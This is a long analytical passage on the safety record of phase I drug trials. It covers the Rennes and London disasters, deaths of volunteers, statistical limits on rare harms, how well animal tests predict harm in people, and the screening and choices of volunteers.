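An expert committee convened by the French medicines agency concluded that the molecule itself was the most likely cause, probably by acting on something other than FAAH. It noted that 50 mg was far more than was needed to block the enzyme. After investigating for nearly 18 months, the American and European regulators also attributed the injuries to off-target toxicity specific to BIA 10-2474, according to *Targeting the Endocannabinoid System in the Treatment of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder*. The best evidence for this is that hundreds of people have taken other FAAH inhibitors without similar harm.

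*Beyond Body Weight*, a 2026 review of how researchers predict human doses, attributes the brain damage to the drug's action on other lipases, enzymes that break down fats. This is plausible, but showing that the drug can block a particular enzyme is much easier than showing that blocking it caused the damage.

Accounts differ on whether the animal tests gave a warning. *Beyond Body Weight* describes the animals as tolerating the drug adequately. *Enhancing anandamide signalling through fatty acid amide hydrolase inhibition*, another 2026 review, reports more worrying results in mice, rats, dogs and monkeys. Several animals died as researchers raised the dose to find the highest tolerable level. Deaths are not unusual in such studies, which are meant to reach a harmful dose. But some animals were also weak and uncoordinated at doses below the toxic range, which is more troubling because the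 drug later injured people's brains.

A Biotrial speaker told a 2017 conference that the man who died had an underlying condition that doctors could detect only at autopsy, according to *EUFEMED London Conference 2017* (Van Bortel, Sourgens and colleagues, 2018). The cause of death was a haemorrhagic stroke, according to *The effects of inhibition of fatty acid amide hydrolase (FAAH) by JNJ-42165279*, which describes a trial that regulators paused for most of 2016 because of Rennes. An underlying condition could explain why this man fared worst, but not why other men on the same dose were injured in the same week.

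### Other deaths

At the same conference, Jan de Hoon, president of the European federation that organised it, gave a worldwide total of 12 reported deaths in phase I trials over 50 years. He considered five possibly drug-related and put the risk of death at 1 in 500,000 participants, which implies about 2.5 million participants. The summary of his talk by Van Bortel and colleagues does not list the deaths. The total probably covers only healthy volunteers, because far more than 12 cancer patients must have died during phase I trials in that time.

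The table lists the best-known deaths of healthy volunteers in medical research. Two of them did not occur in phase I drug trials, although people often cite them as if they had.

| Year | Place | Substance | Cause of death, as far as known | Phase I drug trial? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By about 1984 | Cardiff | A company's study drug | Suspected drug reaction | Healthy-volunteer drug study, run under contract |
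| 1984 | Dublin | Eproxindine, for irregular heartbeat | Study drug, combined with an undisclosed antipsychotic injection | Yes |
| 1996 | Rochester, New York | Lidocaine, a local anaesthetic | Overdose during a study procedure | No, a study that collected lung cells |
| 2001 | Johns Hopkins, Baltimore | Inhaled hexamethonium | Lung damage from the drug | No, a study of how healthy airways work |
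| 2004 | Indianapolis | Duloxetine, an antidepressant | Suicide, days after a switch to placebo | Yes, but not first-in-human |
| 2016 | Rennes | BIA 10-2474 | Brain injury from the drug | Yes, first-in-human |
| 2019 | Tokyo | E2082, for epilepsy | Suicide, with a drug effect not ruled out | Yes |

A 31-year-old man died in Dublin soon after receiving eproxindine in a trial. A clinic had given him a long-acting antipsychotic the day before, and he had not told the trial staff. Screening depends partly on what volunteers disclose, and they have a reason to withhold information that would lose them the fee.

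The Rochester volunteer was a 19-year-old student. Researchers passed a tube into her lungs to collect cells, and she received too much of the anaesthetic used to numb her airway. No experimental drug was involved. Her death is relevant to phase I trials only because some of them also include invasive procedures.

Researchers at Johns Hopkins gave volunteers hexamethonium, an old blood pressure drug, to study how healthy lungs keep their airways open, not to develop it as a medicine. One volunteer, a 24-year-old laboratory technician, inhaled the drug, developed severe lung damage and died about a month later. An earlier volunteer in the study had developed a cough, and reports in 1950s medical journals had linked the drug to lung disease. As in Rennes, the researchers continued after a first volunteer had fallen ill, although a cough is a much weaker warning sign than an emergency admission.

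The two suicides are the hardest to classify. In Indianapolis, a 19-year-old woman killed herself at Eli Lilly's clinic during a trial of high doses of duloxetine. She had passed a screen for depression and was taking placebo when she died. That makes a direct effect of the drug less likely, but she had stopped taking it only a few days before, so withdrawal could have played a part. In Tokyo, a man in his twenties who had taken E2082 for ten days told staff about hallucinations and killed himself after leaving the clinic. Japan's health ministry could not rule out the drug as a cause. Each trial had one death and no comparison group large enough to be useful, so nobody can determine statistically whether the drug caused either suicide.

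Only four of the seven deaths are phase I cases from before de Hoon's talk in 2017. He may also have counted Rochester and Johns Hopkins, which would make six. At least half of his 12 deaths are therefore not among the famous ones. The table stops at 2019, but there may have been deaths since, because a single death with a disputed cause can easily go unnoticed outside the country where it happened.

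The table excludes deaths among patients, but those in a trial of fialuridine, a drug for hepatitis B, show how a short trial in healthy people could miss a drug's dangers. In the thirteenth week, one patient suddenly developed liver failure. Researchers stopped the trial at once, but seven more patients became severely ill, and five people died. Animals had tolerated doses a hundred times higher, and an earlier study had treated 43 patients for two or four weeks without any sign of liver damage on first examination, according to Attarwala. Healthy volunteers usually take a new drug for three weeks at most, so a similar compound could pass through phase I without harming anyone.

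### How many trials the disasters came from

The best population count is still from a May 2016 EMA press release, which reported two severe incidents among 305,000 participants. The press release, about the review that followed the Rennes trial, did not define a severe incident, and the count does not cover the years since.

EMA's figures did not separate healthy volunteers from patients, but British figures did. The British regulator authorised 1,016 phase I trials between September 2004 and May 2006, of which 908 (89%) were in healthy volunteers. If the rest of the European Union was similar, most of the trials EMA counted were in healthy volunteers too. Only 66 of the British healthy-volunteer trials tested biological drugs, the class that includes TGN1412, while the other 842 tested chemical drugs. So the safety record that officials and experts cited as reassuring in the days after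 the London trial came almost entirely from trials of chemical drugs.

In August 2006 the Royal Statistical Society asked the regulator, under the Freedom of Information Act, how often first-in-human trials had led to serious reactions. The regulator refused because of the cost, then agreed on appeal. It supplied the designs of 87 trials, covering three months of approvals for chemical drugs and 30 months for biological ones. Sponsors had reported suspected serious reactions in six of them. Four were in cancer patients and one was in patients with cystic fibrosis. The sixth was the TGN1412 trial, the only one of the 49 trials in healthy volunteers with such a report.

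EMA counted only two severe incidents in the EU over eleven years, although some of the other five trials probably fall within that period. By "severe", the agency must therefore have meant something much worse than a single serious reaction. Its count is useful for estimating how often disasters occur, but not how often a volunteer spends a night in hospital.

The same data also show that the London trial's design was ordinary. Among first-in-human trials in healthy people that compared a drug with placebo or another control, the median first cohort had eight members, six of them on the drug, as in London. Officials at the regulator had called the design rather typical before anyone had checked whether it was.

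### Why the pooled data contain no disasters

The rarity of disasters would alone explain most of the gap. If they occur about as often as in the EMA's count, a set of 11,000 enrolments like Pfizer's would have more than a 90% chance of containing none.

Pooled data also reflect the kind of company that publishes them. Pfizer and Bayer are large firms that pooled data from many trials of their own, mostly run in their own clinics. TeGenero and Bial were smaller companies that hired contractors to run their trials. TeGenero became insolvent within months of the London trial, so it never had a long series of trials to pool. The industry told the Duff group that contractors run up to 90% of phase I trials in Britain. At that share, contractors would account for most disasters even if their clinics were as safe as any other.

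An older survey of British companies shows the same pattern. In 1984 the industry's trade association asked its members about their healthy-volunteer studies, and 43 companies replied. They reported no deaths or life-threatening reactions in 18,671 enrolments at their own clinics, and one death, that of the Cardiff student, in 8,753 enrolments in studies they had contracted out. One death is too few to show that contracted studies were more dangerous. The survey left out the well-known Dublin death because neither the trial nor its sponsor was British, which shows how a survey's scope can affect its death count.

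A second British survey, published by Orme and colleagues in 1989 and covering 1986–87, found three severe events in 8,163 enrolments. It is one of the three publications on which the ABPI's figure of 0.02% is based. The survey counted hospital admission as severe, so a narrow definition of harm is not a good explanation for its low rate.

After the deaths in Dublin and Cardiff, European phase I clinics set up a trade body to inspect its members and share data on serious adverse events. Between 1991 and 1998 they recorded 128 such events in 65,205 enrolments, or about 0.2%, not far below Pfizer's 0.31%. But the clinics exchanged the figures in confidence and did not publish them. The body closed in 2003, and its successor did not continue the exchange. When the Duff group investigated the London trial, it received only totals from the exchange, which did not separate events on a drug from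 events on placebo.

The regulator held better information but could not easily use it. Its databases of trial designs and serious events shared no identifiers, and before June 2006 it did not flag which phase I trials were first-in-human. Someone had to match the records by hand to answer even a basic question about these trials.

Disasters become public through the news. The London trial put six men in intensive care at a public hospital, which would have been hard to conceal, and it was reported the next day. The regulator released the protocol three weeks later, after requests from the BBC and others. Because the regulator had suspended the trial, nobody carried out further tests for research, and the medical account exists only because the men let the doctors who treated them publish their records. *Healthy volunteers' perceptions of risk in US Phase I clinical trials* notes that news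 of deaths and permanent injuries in these trials often circulates widely. Another mass injury on the scale of London or Rennes is therefore unlikely to have gone unnoticed in Europe. A single death could be missed much more easily, particularly if it occurred after the volunteer had gone home.

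## How much safety a record with few disasters can prove

Pfizer's researchers linked no death to an experimental drug in 11,028 enrolments. The risk of death in those trials was clearly not high, but it should not be taken as zero, because volunteers in other companies' trials have died. A short calculation gives the highest risk consistent with this record.

### The rule of three

Suppose every enrolment carries the same risk of death, p, and one volunteer's outcome has no bearing on another's. Each volunteer survives with probability 1 − p, so all n survive with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher the risk, the less likely a clean record becomes. By convention, the upper limit is the value of p at which the chance of a clean record falls to 5%:

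(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so taking natural logarithms of both sides gives np ≈ 2.996, or p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three, and it applies to any run of independent trials, from surgical operations to releases of AI systems.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand published the rule in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to fellow surgeons who were reporting complication rates of zero. They applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb because of a damaged blood vessel. The upper limits on the risk ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series. The rule works well for n above 30, and even at n = 20 it gives 15%, compared with an exact 14%.

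Pfizer's trials had no deaths in 11,028 enrolments, which puts the upper limit on the risk at 3/11,028, or about 1 death in 3,700. The actual risk could be far lower. Jan de Hoon's worldwide figure of 1 drug-related death in 500,000 participants is about 140 times lower, and Pfizer's data are consistent with that rate too.

### Enrolments or trials

The limit of 1 in 3,700 holds only if volunteers' outcomes are independent, and in a disaster they are not. TGN1412 injured all six men who received it. In *Statistical issues in first-in-human studies on BIA 10-2474*, Bird, Bailey and colleagues report that four of the other five men on the fatal dose in Rennes developed symptoms within two days of the first man's admission. Because a dangerous compound can injure nearly everyone in a cohort, once five volunteers have stayed healthy, a sixth healthy volunteer adds little evidence that the compound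 is safe.

In the extreme case, where everyone in a trial has the same outcome, Pfizer's record amounts to 394 observations, one per trial. The upper limit is then 3/394, or about one disaster in every 130 trials. Three disasters that injured six people each would mean 18 injured volunteers in 11,028 enrolments, or 1 in 613. The clean record is therefore compatible with a risk of injury six times the upper limit calculated by enrolment.

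Many harms lie between these extremes. As a rough guide, statisticians divide the number of people by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average group size and ρ measures how strongly outcomes within a group are correlated, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they are always the same. Pfizer's trials averaged about 28 enrolments. Even a ρ of 0.1 reduces the 11,028 enrolments to the equivalent of about 3,000 independent ones, and a ρ of 0.5 reduces them to about 760.

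The enrolment is still the better unit for harms that depend on the person. The volunteer who died in Dublin in 1984 had received an antipsychotic injection the day before, so there was no reason to think the other people in the trial faced the same danger. For disasters like London and Rennes, the trial is the right unit, but even counting trials may overstate the evidence of safety, because companies often test one compound in several trials. If Pfizer's 394 trials covered only 100 compounds, the upper limit for such disasters would be about 3% of compounds.

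Some statisticians think the rule of three is too pessimistic. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the pessimism compounds when people combine several limits. Suppose two companies each ran 394 trials without a disaster. If each company's true disaster rate were at its 95% upper limit, the chance of two clean records would be 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 400. Adding the two limits therefore gives a total much more cautious than a 95% limit.

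*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends a Bayesian analysis, which combines the data with a prior, a statement of how likely each possible rate seemed beforehand. Priors meant to express ignorance can give different results. For 394 trials without a disaster, the commonly used uniform prior gives an average disaster rate of 1 in 396, while the Jeffreys prior gives 1 in 790. The paper argues for basing the prior on existing knowledge instead.

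The EMA's count of two severe incidents in 14,700 phase I trials is an obvious starting point for a Bayesian estimate. Adding Pfizer's 394 trials, which had no severe incidents, makes it two in 15,094 and lowers the estimated rate from 1 in 7,350 to about 1 in 7,550. Pfizer's Belgian trials are probably in both counts, so even this small change is too large. The evidence that disasters are very rare therefore comes almost entirely from the European count. For an ordinary compound, the Bayesian estimate is more realistic than the rule of three's upper limit, but it depends on the next compound resembling the earlier ones.

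### Intervals for harms that did occur

When events have occurred, the Poisson distribution, which describes how counts of rare, independent events vary by chance, gives both a lower and an upper limit for the expected number of events. If the expected number is μ, the probability of observing exactly k events is e^(−μ)μᵏ/k!. McGill University's *Confidence limits for the expectation of a Poisson random variable* explains how to find the limits. The lower limit is the μ that gives a 2.5% chance of a count at least as high as the one observed. The upper limit is the μ that gives a 2.5% chance of a count no higher than the one observed.

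For Pfizer's 11 drug-related serious events, the 95 percent confidence limits are 5.49 and 19.68 events. For all 34 serious events, the limits are 23.5 and 47.5, using the multipliers 0.693 and 1.397 from *Lower and upper 95 percent confidence limit factors*, a table from the CDC, the American public health agency. For the two European incidents, the limits are 0.24 and 7.22. Dividing these limits by the number of enrolments or trials turns them into rates.

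| Events | Count | Out of | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious events, Pfizer | 34 | 11,028 enrolments | 3.1 per 1,000 | 2.1 to 4.3 per 1,000 |
| Drug-related serious events, Pfizer | 11 | 11,028 enrolments | 1.0 per 1,000 | 0.5 to 1.8 per 1,000 |
| Severe incidents, EU, all phase I | 2 | 14,700 trials | 1 in 7,350 | 1 in 61,000 to 1 in 2,000 |
| Severe incidents, EU, first-in-human | 2 | 3,100 trials | 1 in 1,550 | 1 in 13,000 to 1 in 430 |

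The last row assumes that both incidents happened in first-in-human trials, which is how *Consider drug efficacy before first-in-human trials* (Kimmelman and Federico, 2017) counts them.

The upper end of Pfizer's interval for serious events is twice the lower end, while for European disasters it is 30 times the lower end, even though the European count covers far more trials. Precision depends mainly on the number of events, and the European count includes only two disasters. The Pfizer intervals are somewhat too narrow if several of the events came from the same trial.

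Counting injured people instead of incidents would make the European figures look more precise than they are. Treating the twelve men who went to hospital in London and Rennes as independent events among 305,000 participants gives an interval for the risk per participant of 1 in 49,000 to 1 in 15,000. But the men in each trial fell ill for the same reason, so they should be treated as two incidents with six victims each, which widens the interval to 1 in 210,000 to 1 in 7,000.

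EMA published the count because of Rennes, and a count made just after a disaster tends to overstate the rate. At the end of 2015, the same count would have shown one incident in about ten years. The standard correction of leaving out the incident that prompted the count halves the estimated rate to about one in 3,100 first-in-human trials, which is still well inside the interval in the table.

### Why a median of zero is weak evidence

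In the published trials that Johnson and colleagues reviewed, the median and upper quartile for serious events were both zero, but this is less reassuring than it sounds because the trials were small. The review covered 27,185 participants, an average of 57 per trial. If every participant had a 0.5% risk of a serious event, about 60% higher than Pfizer's rate, a trial of 57 people would have a 75% chance (0.995⁵⁷) of having none. Three quarters of the trials would then report no serious events, as the review found, even though there would have been about 136 across all the trials.

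A median of zero serious events per trial, reported without the upper quartile, would rule out even less. If the true rate were 1.2%, half of all trials of this size would still have no serious event, but there would be about 330 events in total.

Variation in trial size makes the problem worse, because small trials are more likely to have no events but count as much towards a median as large ones. Clustering has a similar effect, because ten events in one trial leave more trials with none than ten events spread across ten trials. Dividing the total number of events by the total number of participants would avoid the problem.

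### How a large dataset can miss disasters

Emanuel told Penn Today that the Pfizer findings provide good support for the general safety of phase I trials. The findings are good evidence about fainting, cramps and raised liver enzymes, which are common enough to appear in a dataset of this size, but much weaker evidence about disasters.

If one trial in 1,500 ends in disaster, which is close to the European rate for first-in-human trials, the chance that 394 trials contain no disaster is (1 − 1/1,500)³⁹⁴, or about 77%. Most companies with a record as long as Pfizer's would therefore have had no disasters, and could sincerely describe their procedures as safe. This calculation treats all 394 trials as first-in-human. If some were later trials, the chance of seeing no disaster would be higher.

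A clean record does little to distinguish between low disaster rates. If a company's true rate were one disaster in 15,000 trials, the chance of none in 394 would be 97%. If its trials were ten times as dangerous, the chance would still be 77%, so a clean record is only about 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate. The record is stronger evidence against much higher rates. At one disaster in 150 trials, the chance of none in 394 would be only about 7%.

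If 1 trial in 1,500 ended in disaster, a company would need to run about 4,500 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one disaster. Pfizer ran about 60 trials a year at the three clinics, so it would have needed nearly 75 years. No company can wait long enough to learn how often its own trials end in disaster, so the regulators' counts are valuable even though they contain only two events.

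### Averages over unlike compounds

All the calculations so far assume that every trial has the same chance of disaster. But compounds differ, and the people who run a trial usually know something about how theirs differs from others.

Suppose 99 trials in 100 test a familiar kind of drug with a disaster risk of 1 in 100,000, and the remaining trial tests a new kind with a risk of 1 in 20. The average risk is about 1 in 2,000, which is about a hundredth of the new drug's risk. A set of 394 trials in these proportions would include about four of the new kind and would still have an 82% chance of no disaster.

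The British regulator authorised 908 healthy-volunteer trials around the time of the London disaster, and only one of them, the TGN1412 trial, appears among Europe's severe incidents. For the other 907, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.33% on the risk of a severe incident per trial. Only 65 of those trials tested biological drugs, so the limit for biological drugs rises to about 4.5%. If none of the 65 tested an antibody that could activate T cells through CD28 alone, then n is zero for TGN1412's class, and the formula cannot rule out any level of risk.

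Choosing a narrower class does not always help. BIA 10-2474 belonged to a class with a good record. Kimmelman and Federico cite press reports that at least five similar drugs had already been tested in people.

If five drugs out of five were harmless, up to 45% of such drugs could still be dangerous, according to the exact formula. Calculating the limit from the hundreds of people who took them would make it far lower, but would repeat the mistake of treating people on the same drug as independent. Even fifty harmless drugs would have been limited evidence that BIA 10-2474 was safe, because their shared record was evidence about blocking FAAH, and investigators concluded that the harm probably came from something else BIA 10-2474 did.

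Cancer trials show how much the average risk can change with the drugs and participants. *Risk and surrogate benefit for pediatric Phase I trials in oncology* pooled 170 phase I trials with 4,604 children and found a fatal drug-related event rate of 2.09%, about 77 times the upper limit for Pfizer's healthy volunteers. The children were seriously ill and cancer drugs are often toxic at useful doses, so this rate can't be used to estimate the risk to a healthy person. Both sets of trials are called "phase I", but an average across them would not give the risk for either group.

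A long safety record for other drugs is only weak evidence that a new class of drug is safe. Researchers need evidence about the compound itself from laboratory tests, animal studies and lower doses in humans. *Advancing Ethics and Policy for Healthy‐Volunteer Research through a Model‐Organism Framework* acknowledges that researchers may know very little about a compound's serious risks when they first give it to people.

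### Tragic consequences and everyday risks

A low rate may not settle whether the risk is acceptable. In *Time to abandon three-phase trials?*, a letter to *The BMJ* a month after the death in Rennes, Metcalfe (2016) responded to the Pfizer study, accepting that the risk may be small but objecting that the consequences can be tragic. The objection is a fair criticism of any single rate of "serious" events, which counts a night in hospital with cramps the same as a fatal brain injury.

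One reply is that people accept similar risks elsewhere. Emanuel had helped to work out a method for this comparison six years earlier. Rid, Emanuel and Wendler (2010), in *Evaluating the Risks of Clinical Research*, propose sorting possible harms into seven levels, from negligible to catastrophic, and comparing the likelihood of each with that of an equally bad harm from an accepted activity. Deaths are compared only with other catastrophic harms, so a low rate of headaches cannot offset them. This goes some way towards meeting Metcalfe's objection. (Pfizer helped to pay for a workshop on the method.)

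The paper's everyday figures, per 100,000, include:

- about 70 broken or dislocated bones in a surfing contest
- about 8 complete tears of a knee ligament in a sports practice
- about 0.03 cases of paraplegia in a day of skiing
- about 0.2 deaths in one of the riskier kinds of car trip

De Hoon estimates 1 death per 500,000 participants, or 0.2 per 100,000, so on his figures joining a phase I trial is about as likely to kill someone as one risky car trip. He bases this on only five possibly drug-related deaths, which gives a Poisson interval of roughly 0.06 to 0.5 per 100,000. The estimate also depends on how many deaths went unreported.

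First-in-human trials compare less well. The EMA counted 3,100 of them, and if they were as large as the average European phase I trial, about 64,000 people took part. The one death, in Rennes, would then give a rate of 1.6 per 100,000, about the risk of dying in eight car trips, though an estimate based on a single death has a very wide uncertainty interval.

Lasting injuries are a harder case for the reply. A year after the Rennes trial, Kimmelman and Federico reported that four of the surviving men had serious, continuing neurological complications. Four injuries among the EMA's 305,000 participants is a rate of 1.3 per 100,000. If these injuries rank with paraplegia on the scale, one trial carries the same risk of such harm as about 44 days of skiing. Because all four injuries came from one incident, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from one to 240 days.

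There is also no agreement on which activity should set the standard. Rid and colleagues use driving and sport to illustrate the risks of daily life, which American rules use as a standard for whether a study can enrol healthy children. Others have proposed the risks of firefighting or kidney donation as the standard for competent adults. Phase I volunteers are consenting adults, so a threshold higher than the risk of a car trip is defensible, but statistical methods cannot determine what that threshold should be.

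Whatever the threshold, estimating the risk of a rare harm takes many more observations than estimating the risk of a common one. Rid and colleagues initially grade evidence as strong if it includes more than 1,000 observations, then check its quality. That is reasonable for headaches, but 1,000 enrolments without a death cannot rule out a risk of death of 300 per 100,000, which is 1,500 times that of the car trip. Showing with 95% confidence that a trial is no deadlier than the trip would take 1.5 million enrolments without a drug-related death, or about 15 years of healthy-volunteer trials worldwide.

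## How compounds and volunteers are selected before the first dose

Before a healthy volunteer takes a compound, the compound has passed years of safety tests and the volunteer has passed a medical examination. If this screening removes most of the risk, phase I trials would have a good safety record even if researchers chose doses carelessly. The screening is hard to assess because the trials produce no safety data on the compounds and volunteers it rejects.

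### Laboratory and animal tests

Safety work begins when a company chooses a target, the molecule in the body that the drug will act on. Chemists then use computer models and tests on cells to discard compounds that look toxic. Next, the company tests compounds in animals, first in small exploratory studies and then in the formal toxicity studies that regulators expect before a first-in-human trial. Companies normally use one rodent species and one non-rodent species, such as dogs or monkeys. They try to reach a harmful dose to learn which organs to watch in people.

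Companies drop many compounds before human trials. It is difficult to say how many, or how dangerous they would have been to people, because companies keep most of the data private. Selection continues once human trials have begun. About 70% of experimental drugs in the United States get through phase I, as Karakunnel, Bui and colleagues (2018) report in *Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development*. Some of the rest fail because of side effects.

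Most phase I trials use a compound that people have already taken. These trials are safer partly because cautious first trials had already screened out some of the worst compounds. This selection makes it hard to tell how much of their safety is due to mild compounds and how much to dose escalation.

### How well animals predict harm in people

Some studies start from side effects in people and count how many had also appeared in animals. The best known, by Olson and colleagues, covered 221 toxic effects of 150 compounds from 12 drug companies. Animals had shown 71% of these effects, according to *Animal to human translation*, a review of such studies. Rodents alone had shown 43% and other species alone 63%. Tamaki and colleagues found that 48% of 1,256 side effects of 142 drugs approved in Japan had appeared in animals.

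The two studies disagree even more about particular organs. In *A large-scale concordance study of toxicity findings across preclinical species and humans*, Liu and Fan (2026), who work at Johnson & Johnson, put the match for heart and circulation problems at over 80% in Olson's study and under 30% in Tamaki's. These results are so far apart that no single percentage reliably summarizes how well animal tests work.

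*Current nonclinical testing paradigm enables safe entry to First-In-Human clinical trials*, a paper by a group of drug companies called the IQ Consortium, compared animal and human results for 182 drugs. When animals showed a toxic effect, people had it too in 43% of cases. The more important figure for a volunteer is that people did not have a toxic effect in 86% of the cases where animals had not shown it.

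*Safety testing and animal research*, a page by the British advocacy group Understanding Animal Research, claims much more for animal tests than the evidence supports. It gives 86% as their average accuracy, but in the consortium's study that figure is the reliability of a clean result only. It also credits the tests with keeping serious adverse events in trials to about 0.3%. Pfizer's rate was about that, but investigators attributed most of the events to something other than the drug, and no animal test could have prevented those.

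A clean animal result is less informative than its reliability suggests, because most drugs do not cause most toxic effects. Suppose animals show a given toxic effect in a fifth of cases. The consortium's percentages then imply that people have the effect in about 20% of all cases (0.2 × 0.43 + 0.8 × 0.14). Always predicting no harm, without any animal tests, would be right about 80% of the time. A clean animal result raises that to 86%, which cuts the chance of the effect from about 20% to 14%. This reduction is useful, but most of the risk remains. However, these percentages cover toxic effects of every kind, and animal tests may be better at detecting the lethal ones.

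Critics of animal testing focus on results that show no toxicity, because those results allow a drug into human trials. *Recent efforts to elucidate the scientific validity of animal-based drug tests* quotes Clark and Steger-Hartmann's analysis of more than 3,000 drugs, which found that the absence of an effect in animals did not predict safety in people well. Van Norman (2019) also calls animals poor predictors in *Limitations of Animal Studies for Predicting Toxicity in Clinical Trials*. The critics and the consortium can both be right, because a drug predicted to be safe usually is, even when the animal test adds little information.

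Cancer drugs are a harder test of animal studies because they cause more harm. *Pre-clinical animal models are poor predictors of human toxicities in phase 1* compared animal and human results for 108 cancer drugs and found that the animal results did not accurately predict side effects in humans. The paper notes that phase I trials are small, so some of the effects seen in animals may have appeared in patients later.

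All these studies share a more basic limit, which is that they leave out the compounds on which animal tests may have prevented the most harm. If a compound causes liver failure in dogs, the company will usually abandon it, and nobody learns what it would have done to people. Many of the studies also rely mainly on approved drugs, whose side effects are milder or easier to manage. Liu and Fan's dataset of 7,565 drugs includes experimental ones, but only if both animals and people had at least one recorded adverse event. It therefore leaves out any drug that harmed people after causing no recorded adverse events in animals, which is the most worrying kind of failure and close to what happened with TGN1412.

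### Why some products go to patients instead

Researchers have traditionally tested older cancer drugs only on patients. These drugs kill dividing cells and can permanently damage DNA, and the dose that works is close to the dose that causes serious harm. A healthy volunteer would take these risks for no medical benefit.

Newer cancer drugs often act on a single molecule and are less toxic. Karakunnel and colleagues report that the FDA, the American medicines regulator, supports healthy-volunteer studies of cancer drugs that do not kill cells, with one or two doses at most. The healthy-volunteer record therefore excludes the most toxic cancer drugs and includes milder ones only at low exposure.

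Gene therapies raise a different problem. Many use an adeno-associated virus (AAV) to carry a gene into the body's cells, and doctors cannot remove it afterwards. The first dose also tends to provoke antibodies against the virus, so a second may not work. Huxiu's *又一例基因治疗患儿死亡背后* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, explains that doctors therefore cannot start a patient on a small dose and raise it later, and that a patient whose only dose is too low loses the chance of effective treatment. Healthy volunteers who took a dose would lose the same chance if they later needed the therapy.

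Some cell therapies require chemotherapy to prepare the body for the new cells. That alone is a strong reason not to give them to healthy people.

### How clinics screen volunteers

*Incidental findings in UK healthy volunteers screened for a COVID-19 vaccine trial* (Hodgson, Iveson and colleagues, 2021) gives an unusually detailed account of screening for a combined phase I/II trial at five British centres in spring 2020. Some selection took place before anyone arrived, because the information sheet stated that the trial would not accept people with chronic diseases.

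Of the 1,943 people who came, staff turned away 105 before any examination or tests, for reasons such as recent travel or an illness they disclosed. Among the other 1,838, doctors found at least one previously unknown abnormality of possible importance in 510 (27.7%), and they excluded 355 (19%) because of such findings. Others dropped out over practical matters, weight or exposure to COVID-19. In the end 1,016 people joined, or 55% of those examined. (The paper gives 60.2%, which does not match its own counts.)

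Many of the abnormalities were minor or false. The most common included a slow pulse (8%, often a sign of fitness), raised blood pressure (7%), blood in the urine (7%) and a raised level of the liver enzyme ALT (5.9%). When staff retested 53 people who had shown blood in their urine, 30 had none. Every low potassium reading came from Oxford, where air temperature and delays in processing samples had probably distorted the results. Only about one person in 238 had signs of a new infection with HIV or hepatitis.

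Two older British studies counted only newly discovered medical conditions and found them in 9.7% of 1,293 volunteers in one and 2.3% of 990 in the other. So screening turns away many more people than are ill. The applicants are not exceptionally fit, either. In the vaccine trial, 21% drank more than the recommended limit, 10% smoked and 9.7% were obese. Test results can also change quickly. Of 1,700 people with normal blood tests at screening, 53 had an abnormal one on the day of vaccination.

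The researchers were allowed to analyse only the data from before enrolment, so they could not tell whether people with abnormalities fared worse in the trial. A rough calculation shows how much screening might matter. If Pfizer's clinics had admitted everyone with a suspicious finding, and these people had made up a fifth of participants and each run ten times the usual risk of a drug-related serious event, the rate would have been 2.8 per 1,000 enrolments instead of 1.0. Ten times is probably too high, because many findings are false alarms. But the calculation leaves out people with known chronic diseases, most of whom never apply.

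Screening is most useful against harms that depend on the person, such as a heart attack in someone with narrowed arteries. It also reduces the number of serious events unrelated to the drug. It could not have prevented the London disaster, since all the men had passed a health screen, but their good health may have helped them survive. *Characteristics, Motivations, and Preferences of Healthy Volunteers in Phase I Clinical Trials* (Rein-Hedin, Schultzberg and colleagues, 2025) notes that healthy people usually tolerate unexpected reactions better than patients do.

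### How volunteers choose among trials

Volunteers also select trials. Fisher, Monahan and Walker (2019) interviewed 178 people at seven American clinics for *Picking and Choosing Among Phase I Trials*. Nearly four in five had been in a trial before, and just over half had been in at least five. Many avoided drugs for the brain, cancer or HIV, and some refused trials with spinal taps or muscle biopsies. They often took high pay as a sign that a trial was risky, although clinics are supposed to pay for time and inconvenience rather than risk.

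Some of the volunteers' rules for choosing trials are sensible. Several people considered repeated doses riskier than a single dose, which was true of the drug in Rennes. Others are unreliable. One man turned down trials with doses above 500 mg, but some drugs are dangerous in tiny amounts, and the dose in London was only about 8 mg for an 80 kg man. Volunteers also disagreed about first-in-human trials. One woman wanted to be in the first cohort because it gets the lowest dose, while another volunteer preferred to let someone else go first. Neither choice is always safer, since the London trial injured its first cohort and the Rennes trial injured a much later one.

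Rein-Hedin and colleagues surveyed 135 people who had just completed a phase I trial in Sweden. Of these, 54% said they would be likely to join a first-in-human trial, and 47% a trial of a drug meant to affect the brain. Only 40% would be likely to join a trial if animals had suffered serious side effects at much higher doses. This reluctance is partly misplaced, because a lack of harm in animals may mean that researchers did not test high enough doses. Just 3% had been fairly or very worried about side effects in their own trial, probably because worried people tend not to volunteer.

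These preferences affect who takes the risk more than how much risk there is. When an experienced volunteer turns down a trial, the clinic can usually find someone else, so the same number of people take the drug. Such refusals would lower the overall rate of harm only if they left the riskiest trials unable to recruit. Repeat volunteering might also lower the rate if people who react badly do not volunteer again.

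### Cancer trials in children

Phase I cancer trials in children, which test more toxic drugs in sicker people, offer rough evidence that careful dose escalation alone is not enough to keep participants safe. *Risk and surrogate benefit for pediatric Phase I trials in oncology* classed the dosing in 85% of its 170 trials as conservative, meaning that the first increase was less than a doubling. In 65% of the trials, researchers had already completed a phase I trial in adults, so they knew more about the drug than they would in a first-in-human trial. The estimated rate of fatal drug-related events was still 2.09%.

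That figure comes from only 70 of the review's 170 trials, the ones that reported clearly on drug-related deaths. They had 37 such deaths among 1,838 patients (by coincidence, also the number examined for the vaccine trial). Trials with deaths may have been more likely to report on them. But even if the other 100 trials had none, the rate across all 4,604 children in the review would be 0.8%, about 30 times the upper limit for Pfizer's healthy volunteers. Severe and life-threatening drug-related events were also far more common, at 1.32 per child, compared with about 0.02 severe events from all causes per enrolment among Pfizer's volunteers.

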